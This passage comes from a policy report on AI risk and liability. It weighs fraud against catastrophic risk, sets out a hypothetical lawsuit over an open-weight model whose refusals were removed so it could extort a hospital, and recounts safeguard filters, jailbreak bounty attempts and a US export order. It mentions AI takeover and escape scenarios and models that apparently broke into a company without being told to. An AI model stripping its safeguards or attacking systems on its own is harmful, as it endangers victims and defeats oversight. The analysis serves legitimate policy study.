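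Equal sums of money can also do unequal harm. A retired person who loses $20,000 may lose her home, while the same loss would barely affect a bank. People aged 60 and over reported about two fifths of the AI-linked losses in the FBI's data. Harm can be unequal between countries too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction can hide harm that poorer countries are already suffering, such as online misinformation campaigns in Kenya. A global catastrophe would also be unfair, because it would kill people in countries that had gained little from AI and had no say in how companies developed it.

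A government should also consider what it can usefully do about each risk now. Banks can already delay suspicious transfers, but researchers don't yet know how to ensure that a very capable AI system will accept human control. For that risk, money might do more good in research than in enforcement. But research takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have to act before the results arrive.

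The harm from delay depends on the risk. If a government postpones a campaign against fraud for a year, that year's victims lose their money, but the government can still run the same campaign later. If it postpones a decision about a dangerous model until the developer has published the weights, it can no longer keep them private. Acting too early can also close off options, since a rule may stay in force long after the reason for it has gone, and people can't benefit from open-weight models that were never released.

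### The case for each priority

People who give most weight to evidence and quick results tend to put present harms first. The victims are real, and officials can measure whether a policy helped them and change it if it didn't. A government that can't stop scammers from using chatbots is unlikely to control a much more powerful system, so practice on fraud and break-ins may be the best preparation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, took this side and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

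Both statements came before AI models broke into real companies in 2026, so some harm that was speculative then has now been demonstrated. The general argument still holds, because those break-ins did far less damage than fraud.

One argument for putting catastrophe first is that it can't be reversed. Societies learn to manage most dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first error kills millions of people. As the title *Big bang, low bar* suggests, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves attention. Catastrophe may also be more neglected. Banks, insurers and software companies lose money to cybercrime every year, so they have reason to fight it. No company would bear the full cost of a global disaster, so each has too little reason to pay for preventing one. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that financial firms relying on the same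 AI models each spend too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to others.

This reasoning can justify too much. If an imagined disaster is large enough, almost any probability above zero makes its expected loss enormous, and someone can always imagine a larger one. A claim about catastrophe therefore needs a plausible chain of events and some evidence for the early steps, as well as a large expected loss. Such evidence now exists for loss of control, but not for the later steps.

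Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether the two sides are as far apart as they seem. In a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

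Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040, in which no single harm would have ended civilisation but each makes the next harder to contain. By then fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, automation has caused mass unemployment, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals routinely break into household devices. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response, and wars follow.

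If this is right, cybercrime matters for more than the money it costs, since every attack on a hospital or power company might also leave society less able to cope with the next. But to become a catastrophe, these harms would have to weaken the institutions people depend on faster than those institutions could recover. Simply adding up would not be enough, since at $893 million a year, AI-linked losses would take almost 4,000 years to reach $3.5 trillion.

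Critics can point out that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects. The example also supports the critics, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to measure when a society becomes too fragile, so for now the accumulative view is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast.

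Kasirzadeh thinks that decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the rules on nuclear weapons, and that accumulative risks call for many specialised bodies that watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Governments could use both approaches.

Some measures reduce both kinds of risk, which is a more practical reason for refusing to choose between them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, according to *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026). Attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent deceptive messages, misused real accounts or got in through remote-access services. The Centre also found that recent state-backed attackers had relied mostly on known vulnerabilities rather than autonomous AI. A water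 company that fixes those weaknesses is therefore safer from an extortion gang, a hostile government and an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

The overlap is smaller for investment scams, which caused most of the AI-linked losses. Patching a company's servers doesn't stop someone from sending money to a fake fund. Better bank checks would help the victims but wouldn't prevent an attack with a biological weapon. Measures that reduce both risks are a good place to start because they are worthwhile whoever is right about catastrophe, but governments would still have to divide the rest of their money between fraud prevention, public health and research on controlling AI.

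### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think warnings about extinction have already skewed that division by drawing attention away from present harms and towards speculation that suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were from Britain and the rest were American.

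One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

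The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In every group of the third and largest experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both similarly. This is surprising if one of them is human extinction, and may mean that people found the scale hard to use.

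The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants. A few headlines probably don't distract people from present harms, although a small effect remains possible.

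The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a handful of headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also can't show how it affects ministers, journalists and researchers, who may follow the subject every day. Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024, before the incidents of 2026 made loss of control a more concrete worry.

The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction changes budgets or laws. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but governments have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debate. Officials might move staff from fraud to catastrophic risk even if voters remained just as concerned about fraud. Alarm about extinction could also help the fight against fraud, if it persuaded a government to create an AI agency that then dealt with scams as well.

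Finding out whether warnings about catastrophe draw government effort away from fraud would require records of what governments did, such as how many investigators they assigned to each problem before and after public alarm increased. Even then, the cause might be hard to establish. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and leaves ordinary fraud to other laws, but that doesn't show that legislators would have passed a law on AI fraud if nobody had warned them about catastrophe.

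## Who should pay when a published model is used in a crime?

Suppose someone alters an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then posts the altered version online. A criminal downloads it, runs it on rented cloud computers and uses it to break into a hospital through a flaw in its records software. The criminal locks the records and demands a ransom. The hospital doesn't pay, but rebuilding its systems and cancelling appointments costs it $10 million. One patient suffers a permanent injury because surgeons have to postpone an operation.

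The criminal should pay for all of the harm, and courts in almost any country would agree. A June 2026 executive order directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. But police may never identify the criminal. The hospital and the patient would then seek compensation from the stranger who altered the model, the developer that trained it, the site that hosts the altered version, the cloud company and the maker of the records software. The patient could also sue the hospital.

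### Who was careless?

Unless a special law applies, both victims would usually have to prove negligence. They would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming them), that the defendant didn't take those precautions, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

The patient's claim against the hospital is the most conventional. Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care, and if a fix for the flaw had been available for six months, the hospital would have to explain why it hadn't installed it. It could argue that most organisations are just as slow, but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

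The maker of the records software is responsible for the flaw. Its contract with the hospital probably limits what it owes the hospital, but the patient never signed that contract.

The hosting site and the cloud company can argue that they don't normally have to look for signs of crime in everything their customers store or run. A warning would weaken that defence. A site that kept the altered model online after learning that extortionists were using it would struggle to show it had been careful.

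The stranger's responsibility depends largely on why they shared the altered model. Someone who advertised it to extortionists would be easier to blame than a researcher who shared it with colleagues, but may have used a false name and have no money.

The original developer is publicly known and may have plenty of money. American courts recognise a duty to prevent physical injury more readily than a duty to prevent purely financial loss, so the patient would have a better chance of successfully suing the developer than the hospital would.

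Both would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the carelessness was publishing the weights at all, this is the question of marginal risk applied to a single crime. In the earlier invented example, the release was necessary for 10 percent of the attacks if closed models were poorly guarded, and for 60 percent if they were well guarded. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a court that knew nothing else about the attack on the hospital would find for the developer in the first case and against it in the second. The outcome would therefore depend on how well the developer's competitors protected their own models. Courts prefer evidence about the particular criminal, such as proof that a closed service had banned them, but an anonymous attacker may leave none.

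The developer would also argue that the criminal's decision to attack broke the chain of causation between the model's release and the injury. Courts have traditionally accepted this argument for deliberate crimes, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door for months may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks. Every documented attack with an AI model makes it harder for developers to call the next one unforeseeable. But foreseeability alone doesn't make a company liable. Carmakers don't have to compensate banks for robberies, even though they know that some robbers escape by car.

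Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for treating advanced AI the same way, because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. The argument fits cases where a developer's own model breaks into a company during a test. It is weaker in the hospital's case, because courts usually apply the rule to whoever sets off the explosives rather than to their manufacturer.

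The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for careful developers. OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before release. That testing would help it answer a negligence claim but wouldn't protect it under strict liability.

### What changes in Europe on December 9

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will make some claims easier for the patient, but not for the hospital. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

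A product is placed on the market when a business first supplies it in the EU, so the directive doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro or other models already available there. The directive might cover an altered version that appears later, because a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally, so the hospital can't use it to recover its $10 million. The injured patient can claim, but patients whose records the criminal only copied can't, unless the theft caused them a medically recognised psychological injury. Data-protection law may give them a separate claim.

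The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an altered model is probably exempt. A company isn't exempt just because the download is free, since commercial supply includes products that a business gives away. According to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

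Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 looks commercial. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and that revenue from Moonshot's paid service has reportedly tripled since the release. If Moonshot published a similar model next year, the exemption might protect a volunteer who removed the model's refusals but not Moonshot, which had trained the model to refuse.

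The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. But courts must take foreseeable uses into account, so they might find a model defective if it readily helps extortionists. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that the model is defective unless the company proves otherwise.

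The developer could argue that the model became defective only when the stranger removed its refusals, but the patient could reply that refusals so easy to remove were a defect from the start. The stranger might not count as a manufacturer. Where no other product-safety rule sets a threshold, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee it, and developers of open-weight models know that people remove refusals.

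If the patient proves a defect, neither the criminal's involvement nor the hospital's slow patching will reduce what the developer owes. No contract or national law can cap the patient's compensation. The patient may have an easier case against the maker of the records software, because a company that controls its software can be liable for failing to supply the security updates needed to keep it safe. If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either.

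A distributor can also become liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. The same rule covers some online marketplaces, but it's less clear whether it covers a site that shares models for free. A business that sells a downloaded model under its own name counts as a manufacturer, but a cloud company that only rents out computers probably doesn't.

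The hospital would have to rely on national law, which would usually require it to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make that easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among everyone between a model's developer and its final user. The recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for a new law.

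### American states and California's vetoed bill

In the United States, the hospital and the patient would rely mainly on state law about negligence and defective products. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

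In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against critical harms. These included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The attack on the hospital would have fallen far below the bill's damage threshold.

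Critics objected that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing weights. Early versions required developers to be able to shut down their models. *Thoughts on SB 1047* concluded that the bill would in effect ban the open release of models with hazardous capabilities, and considered this reasonable if the threshold for "hazardous" was set correctly. Amendments later limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers would still have had to consider what others might do with altered versions.

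A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued that the bill was too weak because the attorney general would have had to prove that a developer's safety plan was inadequate. It favored strict liability and responded to concerns about innovation by noting that developers would pay only for harm they cause.

Strict liability works better for closed models than for open ones. Suppose an open release brings users $500 million in benefits, causes $50 million in harm and earns its developer $20 million. The developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $30 million, so it wouldn't publish, and society would lose a net benefit of $450 million. The developer of a closed model can charge users for more of the benefit, so it has more money to pay for the harm. A subsidy for useful open models could correct this, but someone would have to decide which models deserved it.

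An Illinois bill, *SB3444*, takes the opposite approach. Developers that publish the safety reports it sets out would not be liable for the worst disasters, such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly.

### Would the proposals in Washington cover the hospital?

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican released it as a discussion draft in the week of December 4. The Act probably wouldn't cover the hospital attack, because the model did what the criminal intended. It is much more likely to cover the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack that company.

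The answer would change if "unintended" referred to the developer's intentions, because developers don't intend their models to extort hospitals. Some cases are also mixed. If the criminal had told the model to copy the records and it had also deleted them, the deletion might count as unintended even though the break-in wouldn't.

The outline that preceded the draft also includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Penalties might make developers more careful, but the money normally goes to the government rather than to victims. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

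The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. As Sharma describes it, a company would be liable whether or not anyone used the model to commit a crime. If the altered model was Chinese, the order could apply to the hosting site and perhaps the cloud company. It wouldn't apply if the criminal had used Meta's Muse Spark Open, though the harm to the hospital would be the same. Executive orders generally can't give victims a new right to sue, so the hospital and the patient might get nothing even if the host paid a fine.

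Other proposals might come closer to covering criminal misuse:

- In late September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models over misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. This is the clearest attempt to cover crimes like the one against the hospital.
- A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Victims might gain a federal claim and lose a state one.
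- The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports for Semafor. An agent that a criminal builds from downloaded weights may not count as the developer's.
- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill on product liability, defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies an AI system, according to the text on Congress.wiki. That could make the stranger liable, if anyone could find them.

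The most direct rule for open weights is in a July model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from its published weights, including altered versions, for five years after release. Hosting sites, cloud companies and users would be exempt. Locking one hospital's computers probably isn't a catastrophe, so neither victim could rely on this bill. A second model bill, on defective products, treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen someone removing the model's refusals.

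Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI. It might also push AI companies to compete with their own customers, because a developer that has to pay for customers' mistakes may prefer to offer legal or medical services itself rather than sell its model to firms that do.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

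A court or legislature could place liability on the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, rather than on the one that behaved worst. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution, so society spends less in total on accidents and on preventing them.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) suggests that the companies providing access to AI models may be able to prevent crime most cheaply. They can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. Stout recommends that governments focus on these companies and leave published weights alone.

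The example below tests that suggestion, again with invented numbers. A thousand hospitals each face a 5 percent annual chance of an attack that costs $10 million, so their combined expected loss is $500 million a year. Each row covers one precaution by itself.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Expected loss prevented | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker delivers fixes faster | $2 million | $100 million | $50 |
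| Companies hosting models watch for abuse | $10 million | $50 million | $5 |
| Hospitals keep separate backups | $100 million | $250 million | $2.50 |
| Developer trains in stronger refusals | $5 million | $2.5 million | $0.50 |

The software maker can prevent the attack at the lowest cost here because one fix protects every hospital. The model's developer comes last because criminals can remove the model's refusals. If all the criminals ran private copies, the second row would fall to zero. Stout's argument therefore works well for attackers like the one in Zhuhai, who used DeepSeek's online service, but not for the criminal in the hospital example, where the cloud company only rented out computers and would have had to inspect what its customer was running on them.

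The first three precautions are all worth taking. Faster fixes would reduce the expected loss to $400 million, and if backups still halved what was left, they would prevent another $200 million in losses at a cost of $100 million. But if the law put the whole loss on the software maker, hospitals would have less reason to pay for backups, even though backups prevent the most harm in total. Courts can give several parties a reason to be careful by dividing the loss according to fault, but lawsuits over small shares may cost more than they recover.

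The table also leaves out the developer's most effective option, keeping the weights private. For a model with a high marginal risk, that might be the cheapest precaution, even counting what legitimate users would lose. But a legislature would have to write the rule before knowing which models carried that risk.

### Defendants beyond reach, and losses beyond anyone's means

Making other companies pay doesn't deter a criminal nobody can identify. It may help the criminal by reassuring victims that someone else will cover the loss, though a hospital would still want to avoid the disruption of an attack.

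Liability is also hard to enforce against foreign developers. The hospital could win a judgment against Moonshot in an American court and then struggle to collect it in Beijing. A developer with customers or assets in the United States has something to lose there, but one that only posts free weights may not. If liability in practice bound only American developers, they might publish less while criminals switched to Chinese models.

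A manufacturer facing liability can normally make a product safer before selling it, and recall it if a danger appears later. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. The Future of Life Institute's five-year rule could make developers think harder before release, but they would have to guess what criminals might do years later with better tools and further training of the model.

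The largest losses may exceed a company's entire value. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $3.5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $3.5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. A precaution that halves that chance saves society an expected $1.75 billion and the developer $25 million. If the precaution costs $100 million, liability won't give the company enough financial reason to take it.

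Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary cases like the hospital's. Victims could collect even if the developer had gone bankrupt, and insurers could charge more for models with poor safeguards. If an insurer expected 20 successful claims of $10 million each in the five years after a release, it would need to charge at least $40 million a year. A large company might pay that, but a university laboratory couldn't, so the requirement would also determine who could afford to publish weights.

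Because cyber losses are so heavy-tailed, insurers would be reluctant to offer unlimited cover for catastrophes. A legal cap on liability would let them price the insurance. With a cap of $1 billion, the developer in the last example would have an expected liability of $1 million. But victims or taxpayers would bear almost all of a $3.5 trillion loss, and halving the probability of such a loss would save the developer only $500,000.

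American nuclear power has combined these tools since the 1950s. Reactor operators buy private insurance, all of them contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps their liability beyond that. A similar pool for AI developers would raise the amount available to victims and give each developer a financial reason to care how safely its competitors work. But reactors can't be moved and every operator needs a licence, whereas a foreign developer could publish weights without joining the pool.

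The EU's Product Liability Directive rules out a cap on what an injured patient can claim from a liable company. It also lets governments set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people harmed by a defective product when every liable company is bankrupt or nobody can be held liable. A levy on AI developers could fund such a scheme. A broader fund for victims of cybercrime could pay the patient without anyone having to identify the criminal or the model. A flat levy, however, would charge careful and careless developers the same.

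## What happened when access to closed models was restricted?

Compensation comes after the harm, but the developer of a closed model can act earlier by choosing who may use it, and so can a government with power over that developer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to its best hacking model. In June, the US government ordered the company to keep two newer models from foreigners.

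### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on general sale. It explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, that other developers would soon have similar models, and that it still needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

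Giving large software makers access to the model let a small group protect many people. When Microsoft fixes Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never use the model. But those updates don't fix flaws in software that a hospital wrote for itself.

The named partners are all based in the United States. Most smaller security firms and foreign companies had to wait, although maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) could apply. Anthropic later let vetted security professionals use its generally available models with fewer restrictions. In October it expanded this into a programme that has three levels of access and also covers newer Mythos models.

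### What defenders found, and what they fixed

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

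Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They judged that about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. But of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had a fix. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

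In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the lack of fixes strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because attackers could use them. The poor quality of the public record that followed is harder to justify. Garrity (2026) examined that record in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was almost five months old.

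| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings Anthropic counted | 26,153 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 2,736 |
| Listed but apparently not yet reported to maintainers | 191 |
| Reported, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 |

Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. On either count, fewer than 2 percent of the findings had a confirmed fix. Claude also rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as serious, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but took these numbers from Anthropic's published data. They appear to cover only the open-source scans and leave out fixes that Mozilla and other partners made to their own products.

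Too few people were available to check and fix flaws. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Those flaws may have been easier, but the customers also didn't have to wait for a volunteer, because they were fixing their own code. Epoch AI had separately doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them.

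The head start was also short. Open-weight models began to catch up in August with GLM-5.3. At that point, Anthropic still hadn't reported most of the flaws it had found in open-source software to anyone who could fix them. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. If other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

### One model in two versions

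On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a model of this class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing with the hacking filters lifted.

The filters affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, though Anthropic admitted they sometimes caught harmless requests. Outsiders offered rewards for defeating the filters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal method. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent such methods entirely and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch. To support this monitoring, it began retaining records of all use of these models for 30 days.

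OpenAI has taken a similar approach. It concluded that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first gave only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities while releasing the rest broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

In both cases the company decides whom to trust. It can decide quickly and reverse a mistake by closing an account. But a small foreign security firm that the company turns down has nowhere to appeal, even if its work is as valuable as a partner's.

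### The letter of June 12

The government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, according to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His letter required the company to get a licence before supplying either model outside the United States or to any foreign person, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

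Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models for every customer in the world. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report on a copy of the letter. A senior official gave a different reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's response to the problem. The first concern calls for better safeguards on the models, whereas a promise from the company to behave differently might be enough to resolve the second.

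Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over a narrow weakness like this one, nobody could release a new model.

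Public accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. The reports that Mayer Brown summarises describe access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including writing working exploits. The law firm Steptoe gives an account closer to Anthropic's, in which the model flagged flaws and in one case showed how someone could abuse one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account.

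Talks began the following Monday. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day a second developer, evidently OpenAI, limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

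Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which the Commerce Department's AI testers had examined. Anthropic warned that some routine programming requests would go to a weaker model for a while. According to Steptoe, the company also promised to search its systems for weaknesses, tell officials about misuse and involve them in planning new releases. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

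Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* couldn't establish which changes or promises persuaded officials. Without knowing that, another developer can't tell what it would have to do to avoid a similar order.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off most users abroad, but not a French citizen living in Texas, whom the order also covered.

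Business customers make this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically. Suppose an insurer in Ohio has a claims program that runs on Fable 5, and one of its 2,000 employees is Canadian. Anthropic can't tell which of the program's requests come from the Canadian. The insurer would have to check its personnel records, which it couldn't do on a Friday evening.

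With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have kept access open for many Americans by asking business customers to certify who their users were. Some foreigners would still have had access, and the government may have thought a delay too dangerous.

The order could also have interfered with repairs to Anthropic's safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreigners locks out most of the companies' engineers. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But even a much smaller share could include people Anthropic needed for the repairs.

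### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law traditionally covers transfers of things such as machines, software and technical information. Sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. But customers of a closed model get only its answers, not its weights.

The Commerce Department had previously taken a narrower view of its powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the department's website in June, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Such a bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

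Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department send a company a letter saying that it needs a licence because a product might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had sent such letters before, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world. Concern about Chinese and Russian spies doesn't obviously justify extending the licence requirement to ordinary civilians in allied countries such as Portugal.

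The government's best argument is probably that some of the model's answers, such as a working exploit given to a foreign intelligence officer, may be the kind of technical information that export law is meant to control. That would be a reason for the department to control dangerous answers, but most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled. The department withdrew the order without conceding that it lacked the power to impose the controls, so the case may never settle whether it had that power.

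### Critics of the order

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the government had acted on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Acting alone is faster, which could matter in an emergency, but it also meant that nobody outside the department had to check whether the weakness justified the response.

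Other critics worried that losing access would damage foreign customers' trust in American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden cut-off undermined the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad. A foreign bank that has suddenly lost access to its supplier's model has good reason to prefer one it can download and keep.

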